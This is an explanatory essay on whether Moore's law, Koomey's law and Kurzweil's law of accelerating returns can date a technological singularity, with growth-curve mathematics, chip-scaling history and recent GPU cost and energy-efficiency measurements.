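# Moore's law, Koomey's law and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a basis for dating the singularity

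## What are these laws, and what is meant by a singularity?

Moore's law, Koomey's law and the law of accelerating returns describe how computing technology has improved. Forecasters have extrapolated these trends to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will match the human mind, and when an event they call the technological singularity will follow. The best-known estimates come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045.

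Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, measured at the number that gives the lowest cost per component. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described a doubling every year in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) and lengthened the interval to two years in 1975.

Koomey's law is a similar observation about energy. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found that the number of computations a machine performs per unit of electricity had doubled roughly every year and a half for more than six decades. The pace at full load slowed around 2000 to one doubling about every 2.6 years, according to *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, an article from the Norwegian certification company DNV.

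The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's thesis that evolutionary processes, in which he includes technology, speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he concluded that computing power grows faster than exponentially, and that whenever one hardware method reaches its limits, another replaces it.

Moore's and Koomey's laws are regularities in measurements rather than laws of physics, and they hold only as long as engineers keep finding improvements and companies keep paying for them. Kurzweil's law, which is not a law of physics either, is a theory of why such regularities exist and why they should outlast any particular technology. Moore was much more modest. In the passage that the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan reprints in *Moore's Law proposed*, he expected his rate to hold for "at least 10 years" and called the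 longer term "a bit more uncertain".

### Four shapes of growth

What a trend can lead to depends on its shape, and the literature on the singularity uses four.

- Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every unit of time: $X(t) = X_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time. On a logarithmic plot, where each step up the vertical axis is a multiplication by ten, it is a straight line.
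- In double exponential growth the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The simplest case is $X(t) = \exp(e^{t} - 1)$.
- In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with the quantity itself: $X(t) = C/(T - t)$, where $T$ is a fixed date.
- Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling $M$: $X(t) = M/(1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)})$. The number $a$ sets the steepness, and $t_0$ is the midpoint, where the curve climbs fastest.

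The table gives one example of each. All four start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, or within one percent of it.

| Time $t$ | Exponential $e^{t}$ | Double exponential $\exp(e^{t}-1)$ | Hyperbolic $1/(1-t)$ | Logistic $100/(1+99e^{-t})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite | 2.67 |
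| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | no value | 6.95 |
| 5 | 148 | about $10^{64}$ | no value | 60 |

Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The curve goes from 1 to 2 in half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 in a quarter, and from 4 to 8 in an eighth. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. The exponential curve takes 0.69 units for every doubling, so it never reaches infinity.

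Double exponential growth misleads people because its doubling time also shrinks toward zero, but too slowly to produce a singularity. The $n$-th doubling finishes at $t = \ln(1 + n \ln 2)$, which grows without bound as $n$ increases. (The late doublings take about $1/n$ each, and the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum.) The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten likewise argues in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that even ordinary faster-than-exponential growth does not give a literal singularity. Kurzweil claims double exponential growth for computing. If he is right about the data, the curve is extremely steep but still finite at every date.

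Felten also doubted that much in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under the post that human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano is right, at least about the past. Several researchers have fitted population to a hyperbola, as Sandberg recounts in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors titled their 1960 paper on such a fit "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the date on which their curve became infinite. That date passed last month, but population had stopped following the curve around 1970.

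Sandberg does not think such failures are a reason to discard hyperbolic models. The equations of gravity also have points where quantities become infinite, and physicists take these to be where the theory stops applying. If we interpret hyperbolic models the same way, a blow-up date is a date by which something outside the model must have changed.

At $t = 2$ the logistic column differs from the exponential by 6 percent, so a forecaster whose measurements are off by that much cannot tell which curve the data follow or where the ceiling is.

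### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee", the place where writers on the singularity often say a flat curve suddenly turns upward. Stretching an exponential vertically by a factor $c$ gives the same curve as sliding it sideways, since $c \cdot 2^{t/d} = 2^{(t + d \log_2 c)/d}$, and a curve with a real bend at a particular date could not have this property.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a chart whose vertical axis ends at that value, the line stays in the bottom tenth until well into the seventh year. After thirty years the quantity is about a billion, and on a chart scaled to that value the line stays in the bottom tenth until the twenty-seventh year, while the growth in year seven is too small to see. The apparent bend is always a little over three doublings before the right-hand edge, so a chart that ends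 today will show a take-off that began recently, whatever the current year is.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis raised this objection to Kurzweil in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), noting that the supposed knee moves toward the future as the vertical scale grows. Kevin Kelly had made a related objection in his online book *The Technium*, arguing that the take-off is an illusion created by how the chart is drawn. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but thought this was beside the point, and he gave an example. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later everyone noticed when the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, the same increase on a logarithmic plot.

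That is a fair reply, but if the curve has no special point, it can't single out a date by itself. A forecaster has to argue separately that the quantity's effect on the world changes at a particular level.

### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise not well behaved, such as $t = 1$ for $1/(1-t)$. The term entered discussions of technology through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), which recalls a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The remark is a single sentence in Ulam's paraphrase and does not mention thinking machines. Near an essential singularity in the mathematical sense, a function approaches neither a finite limit nor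 infinity, but little should be inferred from this because the phrase was a mathematician's figure of speech.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

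In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used the word "singularity" for a point "where our models must be discarded", which arrives when technology creates minds greater than human ones. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware.

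Kurzweil's singularity is broader and vaguer. His 2001 essay defines it as change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history", and *Reinventing humanity* (2006) describes it as a future period, no longer a point. He has consistently said that nothing becomes infinite. He prefers to compare the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer has trouble seeing.

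By the time Sandberg surveyed the field he could list nine meanings. One of them, infinite progress in finite time, had few if any defenders. Another was nearly the opposite of what most people expect: the midpoint of a giant S-curve, where change stops speeding up and begins to slow. Most usage falls into three groups:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it. This is Kurzweil's home ground.
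- Prediction horizon: past a certain point the future is too strange, or its inhabitants too clever, for people now to foresee. This is Vinge's.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems build still smarter systems, in a feedback loop that ends in superintelligence. This is Good's.

The three views are roughly compatible when stated loosely but conflict when stated strongly. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who shares Good's view, pointed out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099 contradicts both of the other views. The extrapolation is worthless if the future beyond that point is unpredictable, as one view holds, and progress will run far ahead of the old curve if the feedback loop in the other is real.

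A hardware trend can at most indicate when the decisive machines will arrive. It cannot describe what happens afterward, because their arrival is supposed to change the trend. Accelerating change alone provides no event to date, since a smooth curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off. People still confuse these meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but described the transition as one exponential with no decisive tipping point. His statement is coherent as a description of accelerating change, but a claim that Good's explosion was under way would need evidence of a feedback loop, which a smooth exponential does not provide.

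### Four premises behind a date

To get from a hardware curve to a date for the singularity, a forecaster needs four premises, which the following sections test:

1. The hardware trend continues until that date.
2. There is some threshold amount of computation, usually an estimate of what a human brain performs, that matters for human-level intelligence.
3. Software that can make use of this much computation arrives in time.
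4. Crossing the threshold produces a singularity, in whichever sense the forecaster intends.

The first two set a date for the hardware. The third can delay the machine, or in principle bring it forward if clever programs need less computation than brains do. The fourth is needed to date the singularity rather than just a fast computer or a capable AI.

Vinge acknowledged that some of this was shaky. He reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, disagreed about the power of the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most expected hardware to reach parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. This disagreement concerns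 the second premise, but Vinge saw that it also affected the first. Chips become too complicated to design without automation, so if machines never grew intelligent enough to take over the design work, the hardware curve would level off in the early 2000s, by his estimate. The premises are therefore not independent, and one cannot simply multiply their probabilities.

Vinge expected false starts in software and thought that thinking machines would probably not come until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil was more optimistic. In the 2006 reply, he set the hardware requirement at $10^{16}$ calculations per second and treated software as a separate problem, which he expected researchers to solve within about twenty years by working out how the brain operates.

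The fourth premise has had the least attention. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. If the cost of computing halves every two years, waiting two years has the same effect as doubling the money. Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Two people could therefore agree on the entire hardware curve and still disagree by more than a decade about when the singularity comes.

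## What does Moore's law say, and does it still hold?

Whether hardware still improves at the old pace depends on the measure. The number of transistors in a leading AI processor doubles about every two years, but only because manufacturers now join two large pieces of silicon in one package. The number on a single piece takes nearly four years to double. Computing speed per dollar, which matters more for forecasting AI, doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years according to recent measurements.

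### The 1965 cost curves

Moore's 1965 argument was about cost. Making and packaging a simple chip cost about the same however many components it carried, so each extra component made the average one cheaper. More components also meant more chips spoiled by a flaw. If a chip costs $C$ to make and carries $N$ components, and a fraction $Y(N)$ of the chips work, then

$$\text{cost per working component} = \frac{C}{N \cdot Y(N)}$$

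Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs ten dollars to make. If it has 10 components and 90 percent of chips work, each component costs 1.11 dollars. With 50 components and 60 percent working, the cost falls to 33 cents, and with 100 components and 20 percent working, it rises to 50 cents. In practice, Moore put the lowest cost per component at about 50 components per chip in 1965. He recalled in *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995) that the number had been about ten in 1962.

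Chip yields held up much longer than skeptics had expected because a single flaw often covers several neighboring transistors. Small circuits therefore failed about as rarely as lone transistors did, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*. The skeptics had assumed that transistors fail independently, so that if one in ten were faulty, a chip with eight would work only 43 percent of the time.

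Moore based the yearly doubling on different data, five points on a graph that started with a single transistor in 1959. Sixteen doublings from one transistor give 65,536, close to the 65,000 components he predicted for 1975. His cost curves supported a slower pace. An increase from 10 components to 50 in three years means doubling every 15 or 16 months, which would have led to only about 11,000 components by 1975.

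### The revision to two years, and the "18 months"

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. Chip area had grown about 20-fold since 1959, and finer lines had made room for about 32 times as many components in the same area. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning better circuit and device design that wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation. Multiplying the three factors gives 20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000.

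Moore thought the gains from clever design were nearly used up and could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a 640-fold increase in components per chip in sixteen years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. He expected the pace to settle at about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Tuomi pointed out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore also changed what he was counting. The 1965 curve described the chip with the cheapest components, while the 1975 curve described the most complex chip anyone could make. Moore's example for 1975 was a memory chip that Intel was just introducing and soon withdrew. It stored 16,384 bits, but he treated it as having about 64,000 components.

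Moore credited the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, to David House, a colleague at Intel. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," Moore told an interviewer in 2000. House had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) to estimate the growth of performance. Writers then applied his figure to transistor counts. In ten years a quantity grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years and about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months.

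### What kept the trend going

Most of the shrinking came from lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. The finest line it can print is roughly $k\lambda/\text{NA}$ wide, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k$ depends on the process. Toolmakers improved all three. They shortened the wavelength by moving from visible and near-ultraviolet lamps to lasers at 193 nanometers, and around 2019 chipmakers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometers.

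Smaller transistors were also faster, and for about thirty years they were faster without running hotter. Moore had noted this in 1965, and Robert Dennard's group at IBM turned it into a set of design rules in 1974. A switching transistor uses power $P = CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Shrinking every dimension and the voltage by a factor $\kappa$ reduces $C$ by $\kappa$ and lets $f$ rise by $\kappa$:

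$$P' = \frac{C}{\kappa}\left(\frac{V}{\kappa}\right)^2 \kappa f = \frac{P}{\kappa^2}$$

The area of the transistor also shrinks by a factor of $\kappa^2$, so the heat per square millimeter stays the same. Under this pattern, called Dennard scaling, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and runs 40 percent faster on the same power when $\kappa = 1.4$.

The forecast may have helped keep the trend going. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, coatings and design software at the same time, from companies that can't see one another's plans. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps with target dates for each generation, and a company that missed a date expected its rivals to meet it. *Fifty Years of Moore's Law 101*, by HughPickens.com, quotes an essay in which the lithography expert Chris Mack called the law a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If Mack is right, the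 trend is more likely to last than a pattern in old data would be, because thousands of engineers are working to meet it, though each doubling takes more effort than the last.

### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi rejected the idea that the law drove the industry and argued that it "never was valid". He said people kept restating it, from components to processor speed to the price of computing, and chose whichever data suited each version. Even the date assigned to a chip is open to choice. Chips storing 16 kilobits were on sale in 1976 but were probably cheapest to make closer to 1983. The industry's 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its own near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years.

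Tuomi found that the transistor count of Intel's processors doubled every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and about every 54 months across the Pentium families of the 1990s. The 18-month version of the law is therefore wrong. It would put nearly 1.5 billion transistors on a chip in 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

As a long-run average, Moore's 1975 figure of two years per doubling fits much better than Tuomi allowed. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, so reaching 42 million in 2000 took 14.2 doublings, or one every 2.04 years. Growth was irregular, however, and a large part of the late growth was memory that Intel had moved onto the processor chip.

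Tuomi's price evidence also needs a correction. Economists who adjusted for quality had found that computer prices fell 20 to 30 percent a year up to about 1990, and Tuomi converted this into a halving every 45 or 32 months. But those are the doubling times for something that grows 20 or 30 percent a year. A price that falls 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls 30 percent halves in 23. Both are longer than 18 months, so his conclusion still holds for that period. In the second half of the 1990s, however, desktop prices fell 41 percent a year by one estimate he cites, which means they halved every 16 months.

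The economist Kling noted that a doubling time of three years instead of 18 months would, over decades, change Kurzweil's forecast enormously. Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 that transistor counts leave out much of the improvement. According to *The Singularity Is Near*, the number of transistors on Intel's processors had doubled every two years, but each transistor had also become cheaper and faster, so the cost of a "transistor cycle" (one transistor switching once) had halved every 1.1 years.

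Kurzweil was right that price-performance is the better measure for his purpose and that it had improved faster than component counts. But a transistor switching is not in itself a useful calculation, and his 1.1-year figure relied on rising clock speeds, which stopped rising at about the time the book appeared.

### What ended

Dennard scaling failed because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor designed for a very low voltage leaks current even when it is off, and by the early 2000s this leakage made up a serious share of the power a chip used. If $V$ stays fixed while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before on half the area, so the heat per square millimeter doubles.

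Chip designers gave up on raising the clock speed. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold increase. Twenty years later the fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

The economic part of Moore's law has weakened too. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures showing that the cost per transistor had stopped falling after the 28-nanometer generation of about 2012. Falling cost was the point of Moore's 1965 article, so by Shah's figures the original law ended more than a decade ago, even though transistors kept shrinking.

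One reason is the price of factories. In the mid-1980s Intel left the main memory-chip business rather than spend 400 million dollars on new facilities. A leading-edge plant now costs around 20 billion dollars. The roboticist Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, considers the law over after fifty years.

Transistors are still getting smaller, but slowly. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had its 2-nanometer process in full production by July 2026. Names like "2-nanometer" no longer describe any physical dimension. A variant of this process, called A16, was due in the last quarter of the year, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4*, though most customers are likely to skip it.

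Chen (2026) writes in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* that TSMC's next full process generation, A14, should reach volume production in 2028. That is about three years after the 2-nanometer process, and TSMC has promised only about 20 percent more logic in the same area. Doubling every two years would give about 180 percent more over those three years.

### Where the gains come from now

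When single processors stopped getting much faster, designers put many of them side by side. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built for drawing images, already worked this way, and it suits neural networks because their computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how NVIDIA, the leading maker, adapted its GPUs to this work.

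In 2016 NVIDIA added circuits for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 32-bit ones but take half the memory and need less silicon to process. A year later it added tensor cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one operation. Together, the two additions made 16-bit calculations about ten times faster. The 2016 chips also used stacked memory, layers of memory chips placed close to the processor, which more than doubled the rate at which data could reach it.

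Whether Moore's law still holds now depends on whether "chip" means one die (a single piece of silicon) or several dies joined together. A lithography machine can expose only about 800 square millimeters at a time, which limits the size of a die. NVIDIA reached that limit and in 2024 began joining two such dies into one GPU. Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* lists 80 billion transistors for the single-die H100 of 2022 and 208 billion for its two-die successor, Blackwell. NVIDIA gives 336 billion for its 2026 model, Rubin, which also has two dies.

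| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 80 billion | 336 billion | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per die | 80 billion | 168 billion | 3.7 years |

Rubin's dies measure around 800 square millimeters each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, about the same as the H100's, so the second row is also a fair measure of transistor density. Moore counted growing chips among his sources of progress in 1975, but those chips grew because manufacturers learned to make silicon with fewer flaws, so a bigger chip cost less per component. Joining two full-size dies, by contrast, mostly doubles the amount of silicon and the cost.

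Speed claims have the same problem. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024. The earlier figure is for 16-bit numbers and the later one for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of four. Sparsity, a shortcut that works only if half the numbers in the calculation are zero, accounts for another factor of two, and so does the second die. The remaining factor of about 66 is still impressive, at one doubling every 1.3 years, but some of it came from tensor cores, which NVIDIA can introduce only once, and some from drawing more electricity.

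Memory speed has grown more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, 16-bit computing speed grew by 62 percent a year, while the rate of data transfer from memory grew by only 23 percent. To use a chip fully, a program must now perform about 17 times as many operations on each byte fetched from memory as it would have ten years earlier. Programs that can't do this run well below the chip's advertised speed.

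### How fast price-performance improves

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures the chips that companies actually buy. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, its analysts divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{speed}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}$$

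Here $i$ runs over 24 types of chip, and a popular chip counts for more than a rare one. Speed is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. The result is growth of 49 percent a year in constant dollars, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

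The real uncertainty is larger, because these three years cover essentially one change of product generation. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, which accounted for 79 percent of spending by the last quarter. Starting or ending the series a year earlier would give a very different growth rate.

Growth estimates are lower in studies that cover longer periods. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential to data on 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the price analysis because NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for these products. Epoch AI had fitted an exponential in 2022 to data on 470 GPUs of all kinds from three manufacturers.

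| Measurement | Period | Speed measure | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | adjusted for number of bits | 1.7 years |

The two 32-bit figures agree almost exactly, although the studies cover different products. Most of the apparent speed-up since 2022 appears when one switches from 32-bit arithmetic to the shorter formats that AI developers now use, so it may not be an acceleration. For the 64-bit calculations common in scientific simulation, performance per dollar has doubled only every 14 years on GPUs with few 64-bit circuits.

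The short number formats are the relevant ones for forecasting AI, because developers have learned to train and run models with them. The 16-bit trend looks somewhat steeper than it otherwise would because chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and are counted at their 32-bit speed.

Adjusting for inflation matters less. Del Sozzo and colleagues used unadjusted prices, and correcting for inflation of about 2.5 percent a year would shorten their 16-bit doubling time from 2.0 to 1.9 years. Epoch AI's newer series has a more awkward problem, because it mixes two kinds of price. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so the series lists those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but it lists NVIDIA's chips at a selling price that includes a large profit. Google's best chip in the data looks 2.5 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's best, and part of that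 gap is NVIDIA's margin. If competition reduced the margin, price-performance would improve sharply without any advance in technology.

Counting two dies as one GPU greatly changes the transistor trend but hardly affects these figures, because the buyer pays for both dies. It does affect speed per GPU, which doubled every 1.4 years for 16-bit arithmetic in the NVIDIA data, while prices rose 15 percent a year.

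Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the present rates will last, because shorter number formats and extra dies are short-term remedies. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers halved their length twice. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, and models may perform poorly even before that.

Rubin already depends heavily on the short formats. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, it is about 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell version of two years earlier in 4-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. The doubling time is therefore 1.1 years in 4-bit arithmetic and 3 years in 16-bit.

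## What does Koomey's law say, and what limits does energy set?

Computers do more with each unit of electricity every year, but since about 2000 the gains have been slower than Koomey's original figure of a doubling every year and a half. AI developers expand their computing much faster than chips become more efficient, and they make up the difference by using more electricity. Any forecast that extends this growth therefore depends on many new power plants and grid connections.

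### The 2011 study

Koomey and colleagues measured how many computations a machine performs per kilowatt-hour when it runs flat out:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{computations per hour at full load}}{\text{kilowatt-hours used in that hour}}$$

Koomey and his colleagues took most of the speed figures from the economist William Nordhaus's history of computing and combined them with measurements of the power each machine drew. The sample starts with ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer announced in 1946, and runs through mainframes and early personal computers to the servers and laptops of 2009. Koomey measured a few of the early home computers directly, including an Altair 8800 and an Apple II.

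Over the whole period, efficiency doubled every 1.57 years. It improved faster in vacuum-tube machines, doubling every 1.35 years up to 1958, and faster still during the changeover to transistors. Between 1959 and 1961, the most and least efficient computers on the market differed about a hundredfold. Progress then slowed until the microprocessor arrived, and personal computers doubled their efficiency every 1.52 years from 1975. The trend is older than the microchip, so Moore's law can't be the whole explanation. Tube designers also had reasons to save power, because heat made their machines unreliable.

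A single exponential accounts for more than 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. But efficiency rose more than ten-billionfold, so a twofold or threefold scatter within one year, or a change of pace in the last decade of the data, hardly lowers that percentage.

### The slowdown after 2000

The doubling time lengthened after 2000. The 2011 study had not examined those years separately. Koomey later did so and reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the same data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years. New figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly. The press had picked up the name "Koomey's law" in 2011, about a decade after the original rate stopped holding.

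The end of Dennard scaling explains most of this. While capacitance $C$ and voltage $V$ both shrank by a factor of $\kappa$ with each chip generation, the energy per switch, which is proportional to $CV^2$, fell by a factor of $\kappa^3$. With $\kappa = 1.4$ and two years per generation, efficiency doubles every 1.4 years. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy falls only by a factor of $\kappa$, and a doubling takes about four years. The measured 2.6 years is in between because voltages still fell slightly and designers found other ways to save energy.

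In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Koomey and AMD engineer Samuel Naffziger pointed out that efficiency grows 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every year and a half, but only 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. The unrounded doubling times of 1.57 and 2.6 years give 83-fold and 14-fold. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2000 to 2025 would have expected efficiency to rise about 62,000-fold, while the slower trend gives about 800-fold.

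Naffziger and Koomey also argued that efficiency at full load had become the wrong measure for most computers, which run at their peak only 1 or 2 percent of the time. A laptop that draws 50 watts for 2 percent of the day and 5 watts for the rest averages 5.9 watts. Cutting its idle power to half a watt would lower the average to 1.5 watts, a fourfold gain even if the chip computed no more efficiently. In servers tested from 2009 to 2016, efficiency doubled every 1.7 years in typical use and every 2.9 years at peak.

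These gains run out as idle power approaches zero, and they do little for AI developers, who keep their chips busy. Naffziger and Koomey had already noted in 2016 that the heavily used servers of companies like Google followed the slower peak trend.

Supercomputers, which also run near full load, did somewhat better for a time. Koomey reports in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that the efficiency of machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. The rate was the same for the top machine, the top tenth and the full list. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient supercomputer performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023. That is one doubling every 2.6 years.

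### Efficiency of AI chips

AI chips have improved a little faster than computers in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues looked at the best NVIDIA datacenter GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, the same as Koomey's original figure.

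This looks like a return to the old pace, but much of the gain came within a few years. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), NVIDIA's leading chips used 14.14 joules for a trillion 16-bit operations in 2016, 1.28 in 2020 and 0.44 in 2024. The 11-fold drop by 2020 came mostly from the arrival of tensor cores. The 2.9-fold drop over the next four years amounts to one doubling of efficiency every 2.6 years, the same as Koomey's rate after 2000. NVIDIA's B300 of 2025 draws 1,100 watts and, judging by its 8-bit speed, needs about 0.49 joules for a trillion 16-bit operations, so it is no more efficient at them than its predecessor. NVIDIA put the improvement into 4-bit arithmetic instead.

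Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show a similar pattern. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that peak speed per watt rose 29-fold from 2017 to 2025. A factor of two in that increase comes from counting 8-bit operations for the newest chip and 16-bit operations for the oldest. Without it, the doubling time lengthens from 1.6 years to 2.1.

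Those figures are based on the makers' peak speeds. *CEO-DC* (2025) used results from MLPerf, a benchmark in which companies train standard AI models on their hardware, and found that energy efficiency doubled every 23 months on average. The doubling time ranged from 10 months for adapting a large language model to 69 months for an older image-recognition model, probably because engineers tune new chips for the models their customers now run.

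GPUs also account for only about 40 percent of the power an AI data center uses. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) counted the power used for networking and cooling too, and found that the efficiency of the leading systems rose 1.34-fold a year.

| What improved | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All computers at full load (Koomey and colleagues) | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years |
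| The same, recent part (Koomey) | after 2000 | 2.6 years |
| Top500 supercomputers (Koomey) | 2009–2019 | 2.1 years |
| Best NVIDIA GPUs, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 1.57 years |
| Leading NVIDIA GPUs, 16-bit (*To Store or To Regenerate?*) | 2020–2024 | 2.6 years |
| Google TPUs, format change removed (Jouppi and colleagues) | 2017–2025 | 2.1 years |
| AI training benchmarks (*CEO-DC*) | to 2025 | 1.9 years |
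| Whole AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019–2025 | 2.4 years |

Leaving out the one-time gain from tensor cores, AI hardware now doubles its efficiency every 1.9 to 2.6 years.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for the kind of computing that machines do now. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterward it is 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, and at temperature $T$ this takes an amount of heat

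$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room.

The B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on 1,100 watts, so each operation uses $7.9 \times 10^{-14}$ joules. That is about 27 million times the Landauer limit. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would take half a century to reach the limit.

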